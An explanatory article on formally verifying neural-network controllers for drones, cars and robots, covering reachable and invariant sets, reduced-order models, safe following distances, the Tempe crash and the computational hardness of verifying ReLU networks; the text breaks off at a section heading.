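# Low-dimensional safety-relevant state and the formal verification of learned controllers

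## What does it mean to verify a learned controller?

A learned controller is a trained function, usually a neural network, that controls a machine's actions from moment to moment, such as how hard a car brakes or how fast each rotor of a drone spins. Formally verifying such a controller means proving, with mathematics that a computer carries out or checks, that the machine will never do some specified harmful thing. The field combines control theory, the study of systems under feedback, with methods that the hardware industry uses to prove chip designs correct. The main obstacle is that the computation needed for a proof grows steeply with the number of quantities it has to track, so engineers look for ways to base the proof on only the few that matter for safety.

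### A drone and a wall

Suppose a neural network steers a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, in a room, and the drone must not hit the wall ahead. A common model describes the drone with twelve numbers: three for position, three for velocity, three for the angles at which the body tilts and points, and three for the rates at which those angles change. These numbers form the *state*, which, together with future inputs and disturbances, determines how the system will evolve. The *dynamics* are the equations that give the next state from the current state, command and gust of wind.

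The controller need not receive the state. What it receives is its *observation*, which may be the same twelve numbers or a camera image with tens of thousands of pixel values. It computes a command from the observation, the command changes the motion, and the motion changes the next observation. Controller and physical system, each acting on the other over time, make up the *closed loop*. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the loop as a single function. If x(t) is the state at step t, π the controller and f the dynamics, then

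x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))) = g(x(t)),

and a flight, leaving gusts aside, is what results from applying g again and again. Nobody can judge π on its own, because a command to pitch forward is harmless in the middle of the room and ruinous a metre from the wall. The formula also assumes that the controller sees the state directly. With a camera, a further function from states to images sits in between, and that one is much harder to write down.

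A *safety property* states that the system never enters a specified set of unsafe states. For the drone, the unsafe set contains every state whose position is at or beyond the wall, whatever the other numbers are. (Requiring the drone to eventually reach the far corner is a different kind of requirement, since no single moment of a flight can violate it.) Verification always concerns a stated property of this sort. In *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) thought it unrealistic to expect that all parts of an autonomous system would ever be verified, and considered the task far harder than proving every desirable behaviour of a processor with billions of transistors.

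### Testing and proof

Industry mostly relies on testing. Engineers fly the drone, or simulate it, from many starting states and in many winds, and watch for crashes. A single crash is a counterexample, which proves that the controller is not safe. Tests can find counterexamples quickly. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round of an annual competition for verification tools, in which three tools each took less than seven seconds to show that a neural controller for a model aeroplane breaks its specification. One tool started the aeroplane with every variable at its highest permitted value and found a violation within seven control steps.

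A thousand flights without a collision do not prove that the drone will always avoid the wall. It can start from a continuum of states, and wind adds further variation. *Principles of Safe Autonomy* (Mitra, 2026) explains that a finite set of tests cannot establish a requirement for all runs of a system. A formal proof can cover all runs, but only those of a model. If the real rotors are weaker than f assumes, the drone can hit the wall even though the theorem is true. Engineers narrow this gap between model and machine by including ranges for wind, mass or sensor error in the model, then checking that the machine's recorded behaviour stays within what the model allows. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) calls this check conformance checking. The recordings are also a finite sample, so applying a proof to a physical machine still depends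 partly on testing.

Even for a model, verifiers often can't compute exactly which states are reachable. Althoff and colleagues note that for many types of system, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether a given state is reachable. Verifiers therefore compute an *overapproximation*, a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state. Suppose a program can't compute the exact set of positions a drone could reach in the next five seconds, but can compute a box that contains them all. If the box doesn't touch a wall, the modeled drone can't hit the wall in that time. If the box overlaps the wall, the result is inconclusive, because the drone may be unable to reach the part of the box that overlaps.

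A verifier is *sound* if it never returns "safe" for an unsafe system. The box method is sound as long as the box contains every state the system can reach. A verifier is *complete* if it always reaches an answer, which a single box does not guarantee. The usual remedy is to split the set of starting states into pieces and draw a tighter box for each. The tool that Li and colleagues describe first searches for a counterexample, then tries one fast bounding pass, and only then splits the input region repeatedly until every piece passes or the time budget runs out. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

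Verification tools often return "unknown", and this result is easy to misread. One problem in the 2026 competition was a quadrotor with twelve state variables and a network of three hidden layers with 64 neurons each. The controller had to bring the altitude into a narrow band and keep it there, over a horizon of five seconds. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed about 58 minutes, after cutting the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach returned "unknown", although simulations suggested that the controller was correct, and it found a proof only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each of six variables. The drone and the network were the same in all three cases, but the tools' boxes differed in how much they included beyond the states the drone could reach. *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober,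 2025) describes one cause, the wrapping effect. Each box is drawn around the image of the previous one, so it keeps the earlier excess and adds its own. Over a long flight, the boxes can grow to include unsafe states even when the drone stays well clear of them.

### Three kinds of set, three kinds of proof

The *reachable set* at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time, starting from a given set. R(0) is the starting set, and R(t+1) contains every state the closed loop can reach from R(t) in one step under any permitted gust. If none of R(0), R(1), ..., R(T) intersects the unsafe set, no flight hits the wall during the first T steps. The argument also works with overapproximations of these sets, but it does not cover steps after T.

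A proof can also start at the wall and work backwards. The *backward reachable set* contains all states from which the system may, or must, end up in a given target set. These differ when there are disturbances such as wind. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states from which at least one permitted disturbance leads to the target ("may") from states from which every permitted disturbance does ("must"). To show that the drone avoids the wall, one computes the "may" set for each step up to the horizon, with the wall as the target, and checks that no starting state lies in any of these sets.

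The result also depends on whose commands the calculation assumes. Akinwande and colleagues use those of a fixed, trained network. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, an older method named after the type of equation it solves, lets the commands vary. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents the method as a game in which one player picks the best possible commands and the other picks the worst possible disturbances. The resulting set contains the states from which even the best commands cannot guarantee safety. If the system starts outside this set, a safe command exists, but that doesn't show that the network will choose it.

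For example, suppose a simplified drone flies straight at the wall and can brake at up to a = 4 metres per second squared. It needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop from speed v, which is 8 metres at 8 metres per second. If it is 7 metres away at that speed, it will hit the wall whatever the network does, so its state belongs to the backward reachable set even though it hasn't crashed yet. At 9 metres it can still stop in time, so whether it crashes depends on the controller.

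An *invariant set* is a set that the system never leaves once it is inside. If it contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the system is safe forever, not just up to a horizon T. Mitra proves this by induction. The system starts inside the set, and every step from inside lands inside, so every later state is inside too. For the simplified drone, let d be the distance to a line just short of the wall. The set of states with d ≥ v²/(2a), where v²/(2a) is the stopping distance, is invariant if the controller brakes fully whenever the two sides are equal. Both d and the stopping distance then shrink at rate v, so the drone stops at or before the line. The simpler set d > 0 is not invariant, because a drone 10 centimetres from the line at 8 metres per second will leave the set a moment later. The condition therefore has to include speed, even though the wall restricts only position.

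With a neural controller, the assumption that the controller brakes fully needs proof. We must prove that the network outputs a full-braking command at each of the infinitely many states where the two sides are equal. Finding a suitable invariant set is often hard too.

### Three sizes

People describe controllers as large or small without saying whether they are counting state variables, inputs to the controller, or neurons or weights in its network. These numbers can change independently. If the drone is given a camera with 200 by 200 grey pixels, its controller has 40,000 inputs and probably a far bigger network, but the drone still has twelve state variables. The experiments in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) include a racing task with more than 16,000 inputs, which is the number of sensor values, not the number of variables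 that determine the car's motion.

Some results for CORA from the 2026 competition show how the sizes relate to difficulty:

| Problem | State variables | Controller inputs | Hidden neurons | CORA's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind another car | 6 | 5 | 100 | proof in 3 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 4 | 128 | proof in 412 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 4 | 128 | proof in 2 s |
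| Quadrotor holding altitude | 12 | 12 | 192 | proof in 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 4 | 512 | unknown after 95 s |

The two robots match in every measure of size, but one proof took about 180 times as long as the other. The difference comes from the training, which used whole sets of perturbed states for the second robot instead of single points. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking problem to its nonlinear safety condition, since its dynamics and controller are comparatively simple. Size therefore doesn't determine how hard a proof will be, but it does limit what people attempt. No controller in the competition had more than twelve inputs or more than about a thousand neurons, which excludes any controller that steers by camera.

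### Why state variables are expensive

The standard way to solve the Hamilton-Jacobi game is to lay a grid over the state space and compute, for each cell, whether the disturbance can force a crash from there. With 100 points per axis and four bytes per cell, three state variables require 100³ (one million) cells and 4 megabytes of memory. Six variables require 10¹² cells and 4 terabytes, and twelve require 10²⁴ cells and 4 trillion terabytes.

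Faster hardware lets a grid handle only slightly more variables. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved a four-variable pursuit problem with 31 points per axis, a little under a million cells, in 16 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card, fast enough to redo the calculation while the robot moves. At the same time per cell, which is optimistic, the six-variable grid would take about five hours and the twelve-variable grid roughly 550 million years. A computer a hundred times faster could handle one more variable in the same time. A coarser grid with ten points per axis would still have 10¹² cells in twelve dimensions, and its neighbouring points would be about a metre apart in a ten-metre room. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) describes the grid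 solution for a quadrotor model with ten state variables as out of reach, and therefore omits comparisons that need the true answer.

Other methods partly avoid this exponential growth. CORA could handle twelve variables in 33 seconds because it tracks one flexible shape through time instead of dividing the whole space into cells. This introduces slack, which researchers usually reduce by splitting the variables' ranges, but the number of pieces then grows exponentially. Halving the range of each of twelve variables gives 4,096 pieces. Researchers also train neural networks to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi solution, in benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions, but Weekly and Bayen note that such approximations are harder to certify.

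Yet the requirement to avoid the wall concerns only one of the drone's twelve state variables. The competition's quadrotor requirement concerns only altitude, and its requirement that the robot avoid an obstacle concerns two of the robot's four variables. If distance and closing speed were enough to prove that the drone avoids the wall, a grid with 100 points per axis would have 10,000 cells instead of 10²⁴. The stopping-distance argument used just those two variables, but it had to assume that the drone brakes at 4 metres per second squared on command. A real quadrotor brakes by tilting, so its angles and rotation rates affect how soon it slows down, and a proof can leave them out only if it accounts for their influence in some other way. The hope is that this can be done for many machines, and that their safety depends on a few state variables even when their controllers and full models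 are far too large to analyse directly.

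## Does safety depend on only a few state variables?

The property "never hit the wall" mentions only one of the drone's twelve state variables, but a proof can't ignore the other eleven if they affect how that one changes. A small proof needs the variables in the property to evolve independently of the ones it leaves out. This independence is a fact about the machine, and it is much harder to establish than the number of variables in the property, which anyone can count by reading it.

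Roboticists have reason to expect that a few variables will often be enough. Compton, Cohen and Ames (2024), in *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, observe that collision avoidance typically depends only on a robot's configuration (its positions and joint angles), and that safety requirements for mobile robots often concern just the centre of mass. They warn that differences between a model of only these variables and the full model can lead to safety violations.

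### When a small model is enough

As before, x is the full state and f the dynamics. With u as the command, the next state is f(x, u). A *projection* P maps the full state to the few variables of interest, z = P(x). For the drone, z might be distance and speed. These variables are *self-contained* if there is a function r such that

P(f(x, u)) = r(P(x), u) for every x and u.

The left side gives the few variables after the full drone model moves forward one step. The right side predicts them from their current values and the command. If the two sides are always equal, every flight of the full model, seen through P, is also a flight of the small model r, so a proof that r never reaches the wall also covers the full model. If the sides can differ, r may have no flight matching one in which the full model crashes.

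The variables in z are not self-contained if two states can agree in z, receive the same command and then differ in z. Distance alone is not self-contained, because a hovering drone and a fast-approaching one can be equally far from the wall. Adding speed is not enough, because one drone may be tilting towards the wall and the other away from it, and the same rotor speeds then push them in opposite directions. Tilt in turn depends on the rate of rotation. For a drone flying straight ahead, distance, speed, tilt and rate of rotation are together roughly self-contained. That is four variables, fewer than the full twelve but more than the one in the property.

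A learned controller's command depends on everything it observes, perhaps all twelve numbers or a camera image, so the closed loop usually isn't self-contained even where the physics is. Engineers get around this by proving that the system is safe for every command u within some limits, or for every u that obeys a rule stated in terms of z. The proof then doesn't depend on the size of the network, but they still have to check that the network's commands obey the rule.

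Few physical machines satisfy the equation exactly, so the useful version allows an error:

z(t+1) = r(z(t), u(t)) + d(t), with |d(t)| ≤ D.

Cohen, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models*, use the continuous-time form of this equation. Their d is the part of the few variables' true motion that the small model fails to reproduce. In one of their examples, a quadrotor's horizontal position satisfies the equation with d exactly zero, because the small model treats velocity as the command, and velocity is by definition the rate of change of position. But no rotor sets velocity directly, so there is still a tracking error, which is the difference between the velocity commanded in the small model and the velocity the drone achieves.

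### Cone of influence

Chip designers can answer the same question automatically. In *model checking*, a program searches the possible behaviours of a design for one that violates a property. Before searching, it can start with the variables in the property, add the variables their next values depend on, and repeat until there are none left to add. The resulting set is the *cone of influence*. The program can delete all other variables, since they cannot affect whether the property holds. The cone is therefore self-contained in the exact sense, with d = 0.

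Biere, Clarke and colleagues (1999), in *Verifying Safety Properties of a PowerPC Microprocessor Using Symbolic Model Checking*, tried this on 20 properties of five circuits. For one property, the cone contained only 23 of a circuit's 265 latches (one-bit memories). For two other properties of the same circuit it contained 113, and for all four properties of another circuit it contained 150 of 209. The share of a system that matters therefore depends heavily on the property and is sometimes more than half.

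How many variables matter depends on the time horizon too. Over a few steps, only closely connected variables can affect the property, so Biere and colleagues also deleted the ones that couldn't affect it in time. Compared with the ordinary cone, this shrank the average formula by more than 40% when looking one step ahead, but by only about 4% at 20 steps. Likewise, a drone's tilt hardly affects its position over a hundredth of a second but largely determines it over two seconds.

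Whether a variable matters can even change from moment to moment. In *On-the-fly Cone-of-Influence Reduction for Model Checking Concurrent Software*, Telbisz, Bajczi and colleagues check at each point in the search whether any later statement can still use a statement's result, so their tool may skip a statement in one situation and evaluate it in another. The tool simplified about 20% of all statements and cut the time for computing successor states by more than 30%. Similarly, road friction matters little to a car moving at a steady speed on a straight road, but a great deal once the car brakes.

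The dependency graph is little help for a physical machine, because tracing influences back would lead to nearly every variable in the model. For example, a drone's battery charge affects its thrust, and air temperature affects both. The graph also leaves out any variable that nobody thought to include. Engineers need to know how strong each influence is, which is why the bound D matters.

Biere and colleagues' experiment also shows a drawback of modeling only part of a system. They didn't model the rest of the computer, so they let the signals entering each circuit take any value at any time. A proof under these conditions also holds for the real chip, because it covers every input the chip can actually receive. But 12 of the 20 properties produced counterexamples, all of which seemed to come from inputs that could never occur. Fixing the inputs at typical values would have avoided these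 false alarms, but might have hidden real failures.

The same choice arises when a verifier's model omits friction or wind. Letting the omitted variable take any value makes the verifier too cautious, but fixing it at a typical value may lead the verifier to call an unsafe system safe. Excess caution is easier to notice because it produces false counterexamples, which programs can use to correct the model. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, describes a method that analyses each false counterexample and adds detail to the model to rule it out. A variable fixed at a harmless value produces no counterexample to show that it should be put back.

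### A safe gap between two cars

For example, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that should keep a self-driving car from causing an accident. One rule sets the minimum distance the car must keep from the car ahead. The safety property is that the gap stays above zero, and the model has three variables: the gap, the follower's speed v_r and the leader's speed v_f.

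In the worst case, the leader suddenly brakes at its maximum, a_L. The follower takes ρ seconds to respond, speeds up at a_acc in the meantime, and then brakes at a guaranteed minimum of a_F. The smallest safe gap is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)² / (2a_F) − v_f² / (2a_L),

or zero if this is negative. It is the distance the follower needs to stop, including its reaction time, minus the distance the leader needs.

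Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a_acc = 2, a_F = 6 and a_L = 8 metres per second squared. The follower covers 15.25 metres while reacting, reaches 31 metres per second, and needs another 80.1 metres to stop. The leader stops in 56.25 metres. The safe gap is therefore about 39 metres.

The safety proof is by induction. While the gap is at least d_min, the follower may take any action. When the gap falls below d_min, the follower has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at a_F or harder until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. Every such episode begins at a safe gap and ends without a collision, so the follower never hits the leader. The rule doesn't depend on how the car chooses its actions, so a neural network of any size could drive as long as the car obeys the rule. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a formal proof in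 KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion.

Now suppose the follower can brake at only 4 metres per second squared. It needs 120 metres to stop after reacting, and the safe gap doubles to about 79 metres. A gap of 50 metres, which was safe with stronger braking, may now lead to a collision at the same speeds. The gap and the two speeds are therefore not enough to predict what happens next. That also depends on how hard each car can brake, and so on tyres, brakes and road friction, none of which appears in the condition "gap above zero".

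In RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat the braking limits as assumptions about road users that regulators should set, and they note that the values can differ for wet roads, ice and snow. The car then needs another way to detect the road conditions.

Assuming worst-case braking everywhere is impractical because a car would have to keep a very long gap even on dry roads. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated safe gaps for two cars at 25 metres per second under different braking limits. The gap is 1.4 metres if the follower can brake at 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared) or more and the leader at no more than 0.3 g. It is 727 metres if the follower might manage only 0.05 g and the leader's braking has no limit.

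A slippery road is less dangerous when both cars lose grip equally than when their grip differs. If both cars in the example above lose half their braking, the safe gap rises from 39 to only 63 metres. Koopman and colleagues describe a case of unequal grip, in which the leader brakes on a cleared tyre track while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice. An average friction value for that stretch of road would not reflect the difference.

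Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula misses. The formula compares where the two cars stop, but a follower with better brakes could stop behind the leader's final position and still hit the leader before then. Suppose both cars again travel at 30 metres per second, but the leader can brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared and the follower at 8. The formula gives a safe gap of zero, but the follower gains 0.75 metres while reacting and another 1.1 metres before the speeds match, so it needs a gap of almost 2 metres. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that a_F is smaller than a_L, so anyone who applies the formula to a car with excellent brakes has to check that condition.

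Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into regions, such as flat dry roads and icy hills, and proving the rule for the worst case within each, so that the car doesn't have to assume icy roads all year. This effectively adds friction to the state as a variable with a few coarse values. The proof for each region can be rigorous, but the car may still misjudge which region it is in.

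### Where the claim fits and where it is doubtful

A small model works well when the effects it omits are small compared with the safety margin. Air traffic controllers commonly keep airliners at least five nautical miles (9.3 kilometres) apart horizontally. A model of their relative position and velocity leaves out the time an aircraft takes to roll into a turn. If this takes two seconds, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second travels 500 metres, about a twentieth of the separation, so a modest extra margin is enough. A small model also works well for a wheeled robot that moves at walking pace and stops almost at once, since a few extra centimetres around each obstacle can cover what the model omits.

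A legged robot can have the same centre-of-mass position and velocity with a foot on the ground or in the air, but perhaps it can recover its balance in only one of those cases. "Do not fall over" might therefore depend on most of the robot's state, even if "do not hit the table" depends on only a few variables.

In contact tasks, a small error in position no longer guarantees a small d. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) models these tasks with a hybrid automaton, which switches between different equations of motion. A difference of a fraction of a millimetre can determine whether a gripper is touching a part, and so which equations apply.

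For cloth, cables or soft tissue, it is hard even to identify a few variables that would determine safety. Two cables with their ends in the same places can hang differently, and one may catch on a robot's arm. Engineers can sometimes keep the arm out of every place the cable could reach, but not if the robot has to handle the cable.

Some harms also depend on what an object is. A delivery robot may brush against a curtain but not against a person, and a list of positions and velocities doesn't distinguish the two. An object's type also affects where it is likely to go next, as a fatal crash in Arizona showed.

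### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software made of her:

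| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

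The software predicted an object's path from its class and its past positions. It stopped using the past positions whenever the class changed, and it treated anything in the class "other" as stationary. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, although it detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, it recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before.

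The car had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres from the point of collision and travelling at 20 metres per second. It needed about 42 metres to stop, even within the system's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake.

The crash supports the point about omitted variables. The requirement "do not hit the pedestrian" concerns only positions, but the car's behaviour also depended on the class it had assigned her and on whether it still had a usable record of her movement. The state of a closed loop includes whatever data the software stores. With the woman at the same position and speed, the car could respond differently depending on whether her class had just changed. A model containing only the positions and velocities of the car and pedestrian would therefore not have been enough to predict the car's behaviour.

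Bad state variables were only one cause of the Uber crash, which did not involve a failed proof. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. The system also delayed braking for one second after it recognised the emergency. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms.

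The software also didn't need to depend so heavily on the object's class. It could have estimated the woman's speed and direction from a continuous record of her positions, however it classified her. Uber later changed the software to keep this record when an object's class changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 classified her correctly at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Because that version included several changes, the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the record would have helped on its own.

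### Putting a bound on what the model omits

Engineers can treat omitted influences as a disturbance and prove safety for every value within a bound. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, do this for a car that approaches a fixed obstacle. If the brakes provide a deceleration of B and a disturbance of up to d_max can work against them, the car must keep a distance greater than

v² / (2(B − d_max)).

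At 30 metres per second with B = 6, the braking distance is 75 metres without a disturbance. It rises to 112.5 metres for d_max = 2 and 450 metres for d_max = 5, and it grows without limit as d_max approaches B. Fulton and Platzer argue against ignoring unlikely disturbances, since even these may occur during a long drive.

The bound must be justified, and this can require reasoning about the omitted variables. In the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, D is the largest error over some region of the full state space, and the proof has to show that the system stays in that region. For a drone, the region might contain all states with less than 30 degrees of tilt, so a proof about position would still have to show that tilt stays below 30 degrees. The guarantee is also weaker when d is nonzero, because the system is then guaranteed only to stay within a set somewhat larger than the intended one.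 Part of the excess grows with the square of D. The designer can shrink the excess by tuning the controller, or leave a margin to absorb it.

### Testing the bound against recordings

A model is *reachset-conformant* to a real system if, for the same starting state and inputs, its reachable set at every time step contains every output the real system can produce. The model may omit any number of internal variables as long as the outputs stay within the predicted sets. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes this condition as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the system. Nobody can compute the reachable set of a real machine, so engineers test conformance against a finite set of recordings, which may not include every output the machine can produce.

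*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a car brake on a test bench. Friction between pad and disc, like friction between tyre and road, varies with conditions that a simple model leaves out. The eight tests differed in temperature, and some involved water or corrosion. When the researchers fitted one conventional model to six of the tests, its mean-square error in braking torque was more than twice that of any model fitted to a single test. They then added uncertain terms to the model and computed ranges for those terms so that the predicted sets stayed small but still contained all six recordings. The sets also contained the recordings from the two tests they had held back.

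The resulting guarantee is statistical. On average, the probability that a new test stays within the predicted sets is at least

1 − k/(n + 1),

where n is the number of tests and k the number of fitted parameters. With six parameters, for example, eight tests would guarantee only one third, and a guarantee of 99% would take 599 tests. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees would need considerably more tests than their eight.

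More tests of the same kind would not be enough, because the guarantee covers only new cases that are statistically like the recorded ones. All eight tests used the same pressure command, so they offer no guarantee for gentler braking. A similar problem arises with any omitted variable that stays constant during testing. A thousand stops on a dry track could confirm that a car brakes at 6 metres per second squared without revealing that this rate depends on friction. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) adds that engineers often don't know a real system's exact initial state and inputs, so the model must also allow for those uncertainties.

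### Checking the model while the machine runs

A machine can also check during operation whether its model still fits. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a method for this called *ModelPlex*, which is available in KeYmaera X. ModelPlex turns a verified model into formulas that the machine can evaluate as it runs, and proves that the formulas are correct. A controller monitor checks whether the safety proof allows each command, and a model monitor checks whether the model permits the measured motion.

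For example, suppose that in a model, a car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, give or take 1. If the real car brakes from 30 metres per second, its speed after a tenth of a second should be between 29.3 and 29.5. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4, the speed will be 29.6, and the model monitor will report a violation. Real sensors are noisy and may not measure every variable, so *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to partly observable systems.

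Fulton and Platzer use these monitors to guard a controller that is still learning. While the model fits, the controller can choose only commands that the controller monitor accepts, and a theorem guarantees safety. If the model stops fitting, they let the controller choose any command, because the proof no longer identifies which ones are safe. They also reward it for reducing the mismatch between prediction and observation. In experiments this quickly brought the system back to conditions the model covered, but the safety guarantee doesn't apply in the meantime unless someone has bounded the deviation.

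A monitor may also detect the problem too late. A car cruising 39 metres behind another at 30 metres per second satisfies its model whether the road is dry or wet, because friction hardly affects it until it brakes. If the leader then brakes hard, the monitor may detect the poor grip within a tenth of a second, but the follower needed a gap of 79 metres and is 40 metres short. Koopman and colleagues suggest that cars could occasionally apply their brakes to check that they still work as expected. A light touch shows that the brakes respond, but not how well the tyres would grip in an emergency stop. If the car can't determine the grip another way, it has to keep the gap that the most slippery plausible road would require.

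## How much easier is a neural network to verify when it has few inputs?

With a rule such as the safe gap, engineers only have to check a network's commands, not how it computes them. But sometimes the proof has to cover the network itself. For the drone, engineers might need to prove that the network always brakes fully when the distance to the wall equals the stopping distance. Such a proof takes much less computation when the network has few inputs, but the amount also depends on the number and width of its layers.

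### Linear regions

Much of the research on verification concerns networks of ReLU ("rectified linear unit") neurons. Each neuron computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). The graph of one neuron is two flat pieces joined along a fold. Combining many neurons gives a function with many flat pieces. Each piece lies over a region of the input space, called a *linear region*, in which the network is a linear function plus a constant.

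For example, take a network with one input x and three hidden neurons:

p(x) = max(0, 8x − 7) − max(0, 16x − 16) + max(0, 8x − 9).

The output is zero everywhere except between x = 0.875 and x = 1.125, where it rises to 1 and falls back to 0. Tests at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 would return zero and miss the spike. But the function has only four linear regions, and it is highest at an end of each one, so checking the ends is enough to find the maximum of 1.

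With more inputs, the regions are polygons or their higher-dimensional equivalents. A *linear program*, a standard calculation that computers do quickly, finds the largest output in each one. If no region contains a violation, the property holds for every input, because the regions cover the whole input space. This method is sound and complete.

The difficulty is the number of regions. Let d be the number of inputs, n the number of neurons in each hidden layer and l the number of layers. The last layer only adds up its inputs, so l − 1 layers are hidden. The first hidden layer cuts the input space along n flat boundaries, which gives at most on the order of n^d pieces. Each later hidden layer can cut every piece into about n^d more, so the total is at most on the order of

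n^((l−1)d).

For two hidden layers of 50 neurons each, the formula gives a limit of about 6 million regions with two inputs and 10¹⁷ with five. At a thousand regions per second, a computer would need less than two hours to check the first network and about three million years to check the second. The formula ignores constant factors, and an exact count of how many pieces 50 cuts can make lowers the limits to 1.6 million and 5.6 trillion regions, which would take 27 minutes and 178 years.

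Some networks do have many regions. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions of Ternary ReLU* (2025) describes a 2014 construction with ⌊n/d⌋^(d(l−1)) regions, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. At the same size, this gives about 390,000 regions for two inputs and 10 billion for five.

### Why a cleverer algorithm may not help

A better algorithm might not need to visit every region, but the possible improvement is strictly limited, as Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*.

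If the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, checking every region takes polynomial time, but the polynomial's exponent grows with d. Doubling the width of the example network multiplies the formula's count by 16 with two inputs and by 1,024 with five. An algorithm that took 2^d × n³ steps would be much better, because doubling the width would multiply the work by 8 for any number of inputs, and 2^d is only 32 with five inputs. Computer scientists call a problem *fixed-parameter tractable* if it has an algorithm like this, where d affects only a multiplier.

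Froese and colleagues prove that verification is *W-hard* in the number of inputs. This means that if verification had an algorithm whose running time was polynomial in the size of the network, with an exponent that didn't grow with the number of inputs, then a large family of other problems would have similar algorithms, which researchers believe don't exist. One of these problems is to choose one pupil from each of k school classes so that all k are friends with each other. The obvious method, trying every combination, takes about n^k steps for classes of n pupils.

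Froese and colleagues translate any such puzzle into a network with k inputs and a single hidden layer. They give every pupil a number, chosen so that no two pairs of pupils have the same sum, and each input selects a pupil from one class. Spikes like the one above add a point for each input that matches a pupil's number, and a point for each pair of inputs whose sum matches that of two friends' numbers. With three classes, the output reaches 6 if three mutual friends exist and otherwise never exceeds 5, so proving that it never exceeds 5 means proving that there is no such trio.

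A sharper result follows from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables. Under this assumption, for a fixed number of layers, the exponent in any exact verifier's worst-case running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Enumerating the regions is therefore essentially optimal in the worst case. But it's still unknown whether an algorithm could reduce the exponent by a constant factor, which would matter in practice. Halving it would reduce 10¹⁷ steps to about 300 million.

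Relaxing the problem doesn't necessarily make it easier. Estimating a network's largest output to within any fixed factor is also hard, and so is verifying networks whose neurons each have only a few small weights. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) had already shown that verification can be hard with one hidden layer, even if the inputs are restricted to a small box.

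They also found that checking whether a single ReLU layer ever gives the same output for two different inputs is easier when the input has few dimensions. With d dimensions, their algorithm takes about (d + 1)^d steps times a polynomial, so with five dimensions the first factor is 7,776 however wide the layer is. The 2026 paper shows that this advantage disappears in deeper networks.

### A single input can be hard too

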